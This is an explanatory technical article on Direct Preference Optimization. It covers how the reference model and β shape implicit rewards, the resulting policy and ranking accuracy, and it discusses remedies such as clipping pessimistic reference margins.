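# How the reference model in log-ratio objectives shapes what gets rewarded

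## Preference pairs, the reference policy and the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgements, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with a high predicted reward. DPO skips the reward model. It needs a dataset of compared responses and, usually, two copies of one language model, one that training changes and one that stays frozen as the reference model. The method spread quickly, and Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron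 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

DPO scores a response by how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model does, so the choice of reference affects every score. The derivation shows exactly where the reference enters, starting from the probabilities that a language model assigns to text.

### Log-probabilities, fine-tuning and preference pairs

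A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of its token probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. No term is positive, so long responses tend to have very low log-probabilities. For example, a response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −208. $\pi$ stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term for a model seen as a probability distribution over responses. Below, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy.

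Developers usually start from a pretrained model, which predicts text in general, and continue training it on example responses of the kind they want. This step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the log-probability of the examples without comparing them to worse responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT when they built OpenAI's InstructGPT models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

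A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Comparisons became the standard form of feedback partly because people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores when asked for an absolute number, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In most of today's popular datasets, according to Lambert, a strong language model rather than a person rates the outputs of other models.

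### From comparisons to a reward

To get from comparisons to numbers, RLHF and DPO both borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the two rewards. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards of responses 1 and 2 to the same prompt, the model is

$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

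Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, and DPO depends on this property.

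In RLHF the developers fit a reward model to the pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. They then look for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

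The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes each response than the reference does. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Because the responses are drawn from the policy, the penalty falls mainly on text that the policy produces often and the reference would produce rarely. Implementations usually apply the penalty token by token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, while they apply the reward model's score once, at the end of the response.

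### Why there is a reference at all

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is still valid. In their style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because the labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides direct evidence for the worry about validity. Optimising against a learned reward improved the summaries at first and then made them worse, until the predicted reward was negatively correlated with human preferences. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) add the theoretical point that maximising reward alone collapses the model into a degenerate distribution. With a KL penalty, the reference acts as a Bayesian prior, which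 the reward updates as evidence would.

Not all the evidence favours an explicit penalty. In the setting of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It gave no additional true reward at any given distance from the starting model, and the paper's remaining reinforcement learning experiments ran without it. The paper warns that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and its training algorithm already limited rapid change. The case for the penalty in reinforcement learning is therefore less settled than its near-universal use suggests. In DPO, by contrast, the reference is part of the definition of the reward, so removing it changes the method, though some later objectives do drop it.

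### Deriving the loss

The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues begins with the penalised objective above. Both of its terms average over responses drawn from $\pi$, so they fit into one expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Only $\pi$ varies here; the reward and the reference stay fixed, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Now move the reward inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. These products do not sum to one over all responses, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, the normaliser $Z(x)$, makes them one:

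$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

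Take a prompt with just three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Log-ratio to reference, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.77 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.23 | 0.66 |

C has a higher reward than B, but at β = 1 the best policy still produces B more often because the reference model gives C a much lower probability. For all three responses, the log-ratio equals the reward minus $\log Z(x)$, which is 0.77.

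For a real model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since the sum runs over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues worked with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which already allows more than $10^{112}$ of them. DPO gets round the problem by solving the formula for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

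The troublesome term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between their rewards, and so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of two language models. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fitting it to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood yields the DPO loss:

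$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, each β times the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They replace a reward model's output, up to a constant for each prompt. This assumes that the reference gives every response a nonzero probability. The formula for $\pi^*$ also assumes a policy that can represent any distribution, an ideal that a network trained on a finite set of pairs can only approximate.

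### Three margins

Grouping the four log-probabilities by model makes the role of the reference easier to see. The policy margin, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, measures how strongly the trained model favours the preferred response. The reference margin is the same difference under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Subtracting the reference margin from the policy margin gives the relative margin, and the loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta \times \text{relative margin})$. Common DPO code subtracts in this order but calls the policy and reference margins "logratios", which can be confused with the log-ratio proper, which compares two models on one response.

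The reference margin doesn't change during training, so developers can compute it once for the whole dataset and then remove the reference model from memory, which by Lambert's estimate halves peak memory use. If training starts from the reference model, every relative margin starts at zero and every pair starts with the same loss, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, whichever response the model favoured.

Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, a reference margin of −10. After some training, the policy gives them −118 and −114. The policy margin is −4 and the relative margin is +6, so at β = 0.1 the loss has fallen to about 0.44. The implicit reward now favours the preferred response, even though the policy still makes the rejected one about 55 times more probable.

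The gradient of the loss on a pair pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, both with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \times \text{relative margin})$. The reference affects the gradient only through this weight, which shrinks as the relative margin grows. The probability of $y_w$ can still fall, because widening the margin is enough to lower the loss. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities tend to fall, and the rejected response's falls further. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that pushes one probability up and the other down without any such weight. On summarisation it produced mostly meaningless text, often a single word repeated.

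### The usual reference and the meaning of β

The reference is normally the SFT model from which DPO training starts. In the original recipe, this model also wrote the responses that people compared. In a reused public dataset, the responses come from a different model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the distribution that the data came from. They did this for a set of 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, whose responses came from an unknown model.

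Here the coefficient β always multiplies the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the ideal policy closer to the reference, and with an infinite β the two would be identical. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. Notation varies between papers, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses η for this coefficient, and some papers multiply the reward by the coefficient instead, so a larger value lets the ideal policy move further from the reference.

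A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, although it can look like a stronger push away because β multiplies the relative margin in the loss. If judges prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1, and the policy matches it when β times the relative margin equals 1. The relative margin must then be 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.1.

Lambert describes β as setting the KL distance explicitly, which is right for the ideal solution but less exact in an actual training run. Many datasets have only one preference label per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, and β affects how soon the gradient weakens but doesn't fix the final distance. Similarly, Ziegler and colleagues found that reinforcement learning runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. It therefore seems safer to think of β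 as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference than as a setting for the distance itself.

### Reward, policy and score

The implicit reward and the policy can rank the same two responses differently in practice as well as in arithmetic. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at β = 0.1 and tested it on validation pairs. The implicit reward ranked the better response higher in 71.8% of the pairs, while the policy's own probabilities did so in 49.5%.

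If the reference in the three-response example gave A, B and C a probability of one third each, the best policy at β = 1 would produce C 67% of the time instead of 34%, with the rewards still at 0, 1 and 2. If we kept the policy from the table and only scored it against the new reference, B would score higher than C, even though neither the policy nor the rewards had changed.

An effect of the reference can thus appear in three places, and each calls for its own question:

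- Does the reference change the learned reward, or does a real training run recover the same reward gaps whatever the baseline?
- Does it change the resulting policy, and so what the model writes?
- Does it change the score that somebody computes later, from the finished model and whichever reference they then choose?

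## What a reward measured against a reference can and cannot say

The implicit reward of a response is zero whenever the policy and the reference assign it the same probability, regardless of its quality. If the policy is initialized from the reference, an excellent answer and a useless one therefore both score zero at the start of training. The score measures a change in probability, so it reflects quality only to the extent that judgements of quality caused that change.

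We can use a formula for a single pair of responses to work out how much of the raters' judgement that change retains and how the finished policy uses it.

### The optimum for one pair

The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is the reference reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Writing this down for the preferred and the rejected response and dividing one by the other removes the normaliser $Z(x)$, which both share. Taking logarithms then gives a relation between the ideal policy's margin and the reference margin:

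$$\text{policy margin} = \text{reference margin} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state the same result in odds, which are easier to work with. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential of the reward gap equals the odds that a rater prefers $y_w$, so

$$\text{policy odds} = \text{reference odds} \times (\text{preference odds})^{1/\beta}$$

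Suppose raters prefer response w to response l at odds of 3:1, so the true reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. The ideal policy then depends on the reference and on β as follows.

| Reference odds, w to l | β | Policy odds, w to l | Policy margin | Implicit reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1 | 3:1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1:9 | 1 | 1:3 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1:9 | 0.5 | 1:1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1:9 | 0.1 | 6,561:1 | 8.79 | 1.10 |
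| 3:1 | 1 | 9:1 | 2.20 | 1.10 |

With a neutral reference and β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' 3:1 odds. If the reference makes l nine times as likely as w, the same preferences only raise the odds to 1:3, so the ideal policy still produces l three times as often as w. The implicit reward gap is 1.10 in both cases because the odds triple in both. On this pair, the 1:3 policy passes a test of reward accuracy but fails a test of ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because people sample from the policy, not the ratio.

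A smaller β raises the preference odds to a higher power. At β = 0.5, odds of 3 become 9, which exactly cancels reference odds of 1:9, and at β = 0.1 they become 59,049. In general, the ideal policy favours w only if the reference margin is greater than minus the reward gap divided by β. For three-to-one preferences, the reference odds on w must be better than 1:3 at β = 1, but only better than 1:59,049 at β = 0.1.

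### The same reward in different policies

The last column of the table is constant because the reference drops out of the fitting problem. Let $g$ be the implicit reward gap, which is β times the relative margin. If three quarters of the labels favour w, the average loss on the pair is

$$-\tfrac{3}{4} \log \sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{4} \log \sigma(-g)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(g) = 3/4$, which means $g = \ln 3$. No reference probability appears in the calculation. The reference matters only afterwards, when the pair formula converts $g$ into a policy margin.

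Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, apply the corresponding argument to a whole dataset. The reward that best fits the preferences does not depend on the reference, and if the policy can be any distribution, exactly one policy encodes that reward for a given reference and β. Two teams with the same ideal data but different references would therefore learn the same reward differences and end up with different models.

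Researchers disagree about how to judge the 1:3 policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the ideal policy favours the preferred response on every pair. Otherwise, they argue, DPO optimises for a relative advantage over the reference rather than agreement with the raters. They class policies as undesirable if they improve on the reference but still favour the rejected response. In the example with a 1:9 reference, these are the policies with odds between 1:9 and 1:1, including the 1:3 policy.

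Developers who want a model that writes w have good reason to worry about that region, but the claim that DPO and RLHF diverge there is harder to accept, because the pair formula holds on both sides of the threshold. RLHF's optimum in the example is therefore also 1:3, and with true preference rates the DPO loss is smallest at that same policy. Yang and colleagues themselves call the outcome RLHF's optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. The problem, if there is one, seems to lie in the objective that both methods share, which lets a lopsided reference outweigh the raters' preferences.

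Hu and colleagues raise the opposite objection. Their ideal policy has the same odds as the raters on every pair, and they show that DPO moves the policy away from this ideal even when the reference already meets it. In the last row of the table, the reference starts at the raters' odds of 3:1 and DPO moves the policy to 9:1. Adjusting β doesn't solve the problem. A β of 1/3 would bring the policy to 3:1 from the 1:9 reference, but to 81:1 from the 3:1 reference. Hu and colleagues prove a version of this for a wide family of losses that use only the change relative to the reference. If some prompt where the reference is good and some prompt where it is bad have the same preference rate, no setting can improve the policy on the bad prompts without making it worse on the good ones.

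Whether this is a defect depends on the aim, and the KL-penalised objective isn't designed to match the raters' odds. In Korbak and Perez's Bayesian interpretation, the reference is a prior, so if it and the raters' judgements independently favour w, together they should favour it more strongly than either does alone. This defence is weaker if the reference was already trained on the same judgements, because DPO then counts the same evidence twice.

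### What the ideal case assumes

All of this rests on conditions that real training meets only partly, and each failure has a different effect.

The first condition is coverage. If the reference gives a response zero probability, the ideal policy does too, whatever the response's reward. The comparisons must also include every response, because comparing w and l constrains only the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose there is a third response u that nobody rated, and the reference gives w, l and u probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. At β = 1, a policy with probabilities of 0.125, 0.375 and 0.50 fits the three-to-one preferences exactly. So does a policy with 0.01, 0.03 and 0.96, which produces u nearly all the time and gives it an implicit reward 2.26 higher than w's, although no rater compared the two. Chen and colleagues point out that when DPO lowers the probability of both responses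 in a pair, the lost probability must go to text outside the dataset, some of which may be undesirable.

The network must also be able to represent the ideal policy. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so it will miss some of its target margins. Yang and colleagues allow for this with an error term that bounds the largest miss on any pair. Because the target margins depend on the reference, these misses mean that the reference can affect the learned reward as well as the policy.

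For example, suppose a small policy can't distinguish two prompts, so it must give the same odds of the preferred response over the other on both. A larger reference model gives odds of 1:1 on the first prompt and 1:9 on the second. If people favor the preferred response three to one on both prompts and β = 1, the policy would need odds of 3:1 on the first and 1:3 on the second to fit the preferences. Its total loss is lowest at odds of about 1.36:1, where the implicit reward gaps are 0.31 and 2.50 instead of 1.10 on both prompts. If the reference odds were 1:1 on both prompts, the policy would recover the 1.10 gap on each.

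The formula also requires the true preference rate, which a single label per pair can't provide. One label favouring w is weak evidence that everybody prefers w, but fitting the loss to that label alone drives the preference odds to infinity, leaving no finite reward gap to recover. Hu and colleagues conclude that the policies that minimise the DPO loss are then independent of the reference, because driving the probability of l towards zero brings the loss towards zero under any reference and any β.

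Models trained on such data still resemble their reference. Hu and colleagues attribute this to implicit constraints and subtle regularisation effects in training. For example, developers stop training early or use weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small. Similar pairs with conflicting labels may also keep a model close to its reference, since a network that can't memorise every label has to average over them.

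Even a measured rate needs to be accurate when β is small. If 70% of raters preferred w instead of 75%, the policy odds in the β = 0.1 row would fall from 6,561:1 to about 530:1.

With three or more responses to a prompt, the Bradley–Terry model restricts which combinations of preferences a reward can fit. If raters prefer A to B three to one and B to C three to one, the model implies that they prefer A to C nine to one. If they actually prefer A to C only three to one, no reward fits all three pairs, and the best compromise depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. In the original DPO recipe, the reference model generates the responses and so affects how often each pair occurs. It can therefore influence the learned reward even when its probabilities drop out of the fitting problem.

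Training can also fail to reach the objective's theoretical optimum. Chen and colleagues found that DPO training ended far from it, so the pair formula describes that optimum more reliably than it predicts how a particular model will behave.

### Scoring a finished policy against another reference

Once training is over, anyone can compute the policy's log-ratio to a reference other than the one used in training. The effect follows directly from the definition of the implicit reward:

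$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}$$

Swapping references changes a response's score by β times the log-ratio of the old reference's probability for that response to the new one's. This change does not depend on the policy. For a pair of responses, the reward gap changes by β × (old reference margin − new reference margin).

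The policy with odds of 1:3 that came from the 1:9 reference at β = 1 has a reward gap of 1.10 in favour of w when measured against that reference. Against a reference with odds of 1:1, the correction is ln(1/9), or −2.20, and the gap becomes −1.10. The response l now has the higher reward, although the policy and the raters' preference data have not changed.

Both scores are correct because they measure changes from different references, and the policy's odds are higher than 1:9 but lower than 1:1. Starting from the 1:1 reference, DPO would ideally have produced this same policy if raters had preferred l three to one. The same policy therefore encodes different rewards when paired with different references, and in the ideal case only the reference used in training recovers what the raters preferred. This dependence also makes swapping the reference a useful test for bias that comes from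 it.

### Equivalent rewards and comparisons between prompts

The DPO derivation relied on the fact that adding the same constant to every reward on a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Rafailov and colleagues call rewards that differ only in this way equivalent, and prove that they also lead to the same ideal policy. Doubling the rewards, however, would change predicted preferences of 3:1 to 9:1.

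Each class of equivalent rewards has exactly one member that equals β times the log-ratio of some policy to the given reference. It is the one that satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = 1$$

This condition sets the zero point for each prompt. If all responses to a prompt are equal in quality, they all score zero, whether they are good or bad.

The zero point of the score depends on the reference, even when the rewards are the same. Let w and l be the only possible responses, with β = 1 and three-to-one preferences as before. If the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, the ideal policy gives them 0.75 and 0.25, and they score 0.41 and −0.69. If the reference gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the ideal policy gives them 0.25 and 0.75, and they score 0.92 and −0.18. The gap is 1.10 in both cases, but w scores 0.51 higher in the second case. If these were two different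 prompts, comparing the scores directly would make w look like a better answer on the second prompt, even though its advantage over l is the same on both.

Correcting for the reference would not make rewards fully comparable across prompts, because the preference data contain no comparisons between answers to different prompts, so any zero point is a convention. The difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt doesn't have this problem, since it estimates the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other.

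Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* reproduces loss code that calculates the rewards of preferred and rejected responses separately. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows why the averages of these rewards can mislead as a sign of progress. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference, the implicit reward equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. Averaged over the policy's own responses, it equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is then positive. Both results hold for any policy, including one trained with all the labels reversed.

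If the reference was fine-tuned on the preferred responses, those responses resemble samples from it, and this alone should make their average reward fall during DPO training. In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, the rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them widened. Without supervised fine-tuning, the average reward showed little trend and the rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero.

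### From a response score to token scores

Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the implicit reward splits exactly into one term per token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each term shows how far the policy differs from the reference on one token, given the text before it. It is tempting to read the term as a grade for that token, but the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues gives it a more specific meaning. They treat writing as a series of decisions, in which the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Let $V(s)$ be the value of an unfinished text, meaning the future reward minus future KL penalty that the ideal policy can expect from there. For that policy,

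$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The term $r(s_t, a_t)$ is any reward for the token, which in ordinary RLHF is zero until the response ends. The remaining terms give the change in value when the token is added to the text. Reinforcement learning researchers call the whole quantity an advantage. Adding up the token scores cancels every intermediate value and leaves the total reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, the value of the prompt alone.

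In the earlier case, w and l are the only possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. If their first tokens differ, the first token carries the whole score, 0.41 in w and −0.69 in l. Every later token scores zero because both models give it a probability of 1. If the responses differ only in the last token, that token carries the whole score. A token's score therefore shows where a response becomes committed to a better or worse outcome, which may not be where a reader would find the fault.

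Preferences between complete responses don't determine how the reward is divided among tokens. For any function $\Phi$ of the text so far that is zero for finished responses, adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward changes the individual rewards but changes their sum only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The predicted preferences and the optimal policy therefore stay the same. Of these possible divisions, the DPO score corresponds to the one made of advantages. Replacing the reference changes each token score by β times the log-ratio of the old reference's token probability to the new one's, so a map of high-scoring and low-scoring words is also specific to one reference.

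Rafailov and colleagues made such a map for a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The token scores of their DPO-trained model singled out both changes and stayed about the same on the other words. This suggests that feedback on whole responses can teach a model which words matter, but the researchers judged a few examples by eye and called for larger studies.

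## Pairs on which the reference disagrees with the label

On many preference pairs the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability, so the reference margin is negative. The DPO loss falls as soon as the policy margin rises above the reference margin, which on these pairs can happen while the policy still favours the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call the reference pessimistic on such pairs and call the result premature satisfaction, because the training signal fades before the policy ranks the two responses correctly.

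### How the signal fades

Each pair contributes this term to the gradient of the loss:

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \times \text{relative margin})\;\nabla_\theta(\text{policy margin})$$

The last factor is the direction that widens the policy margin, and the $\sigma$ term is a weight between 0 and 1. If training starts from the reference, every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, whether or not it is pessimistic. A pair's weight then drops as the policy's margin rises above the reference's.

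Yuan and colleagues give an example with β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1. The reference makes the rejected response about 20 times as probable as the preferred one, and the policy makes it 2.7 times as probable. The relative margin is 2, so the weight is σ(−2) = 0.119. With a reference margin of zero, the same policy would have a relative margin of −1 and a weight of σ(1) = 0.731, about six times as large. The loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, so DPO treats the pair as nearly learned although the policy still ranks it wrongly. When the policy makes the two responses equally probable, the weight is only 0.047.

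The reverse happens when the reference margin is +3 and the policy margin has fallen to +1. The weight is then 0.881, although the policy already favours the preferred response. Compared with a loss that ignores the reference, DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and more to pairs on which the policy margin has dropped below the reference margin.

At fixed margins, this effect shrinks as β decreases. In the worked case, the weights with the pessimistic and neutral references are 0.119 and 0.731 at β = 1, 0.450 and 0.525 at β = 0.1, and 0.495 and 0.502 at β = 0.01. The pessimistic weight would return to 0.119 if the reference and policy margins were −30 and −10 at β = 0.1, or −300 and −100 at β = 0.01. Margins of −30 are common between whole responses. Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 46.7 in the reference margin for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its preference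 data. Heavy damping should therefore be common at β = 0.1 and rare at β = 0.01.

If every label on a pair favours the same response, the weight never quite reaches zero. DPO would therefore correct the order eventually, given a flexible enough policy and unlimited training, but real runs stop much earlier.

### Rankings that training rarely corrects

Chen and colleagues documented the consequence in 2024. For a range of open models, they measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs on which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. They also calculated the ranking accuracy that a perfectly optimised policy would reach on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of compared responses to instructions. For this calculation they used the pair formula, the raters' votes and a range of values for β.

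| Model | Raw accuracy | Idealised median, raw | Accuracy per token | Idealised median, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The per-token columns divide each log-probability by the length of the response. The raw figures are below 50% at least partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their log-probability regardless of quality. But correcting for length brings the models only slightly above chance, well short of the ideal.

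To explain the shortfall, Chen and colleagues worked out how low the loss on a pair must go before the order is right. The policy ranks a pair correctly when its margin is at least zero, which means that the relative margin must be at least minus the reference margin. Since the loss falls steadily as the relative margin grows, this is the same as requiring

$$\text{loss} \le -\log \sigma(-\beta \times \text{reference margin})$$

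Every pair starts at 0.693. The thresholds for a few reference margins are as follows.

| Reference margin | Loss needed, β = 1 | Loss needed, β = 0.1 | Loss needed, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.049 | 0.554 | 0.678 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.313 | 0.644 |
| −50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.007 | 0.474 |

Average loss is therefore a poor measure of how many pairs the policy ranks correctly, even when it is low. At β = 0.1, a policy with a loss of 0.3 on a pair ranks it correctly if the reference margin is −10 but incorrectly if it is −50. In the second case, the policy margin still has to rise by 50 to reach the correct order, even though the thresholds in the last column look easy to reach. A smaller β only keeps the pair's gradient weight from becoming too small during that rise.

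Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues, with three random seeds each, and followed 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference had ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the policy had begun to overfit. The policy was trained on these pairs, so the result isn't a failure to generalise to new data.

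Some variants of DPO can rank a pair wrongly even when they fit their objective perfectly. Identity preference optimization (IPO) penalises the squared distance between the relative margin and a fixed target. With a target of 5 and a reference margin of −8, a perfect fit gives a policy margin of −3, so the policy still favours the rejected response. Chen and colleagues prove that zero IPO loss guarantees the wrong ranking whenever the reference margin is below the negative of the target.

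### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues counted pessimistic pairs, those where the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, in the training split of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. They used three versions of Llama-3-8B as references. Stronger references reduced the count, but about 45% of pairs were pessimistic even under a model already trained with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference. SimPO compares log-probabilities per token, while the count used totals, so some of these pairs may be pessimistic only because the preferred response is longer.

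Their own remedy, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, keeps the reference on pairs where its margin is positive and treats it as neutral elsewhere:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\text{policy margin} - \max(0,\ \text{reference margin})]\big)$$

In the worked case, this restores the weight of 0.731. The change adds almost no computing time, since DPO already needs the reference margin.

Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by training one model with DPO and one with clipping, both from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B checkpoint and with the same SFT reference, learning rate and β. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9% with DPO and 60.4% with clipping. A GPT-4 judge preferred the clipped model's responses to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time, which matches DPO's accuracy only by coincidence. The researchers also trained a DPO model with an added fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses,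 which helped much less. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, where the judge compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Training of Llama-3-8B-Base | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO plus fine-tuning loss | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
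| Clipping alone | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |
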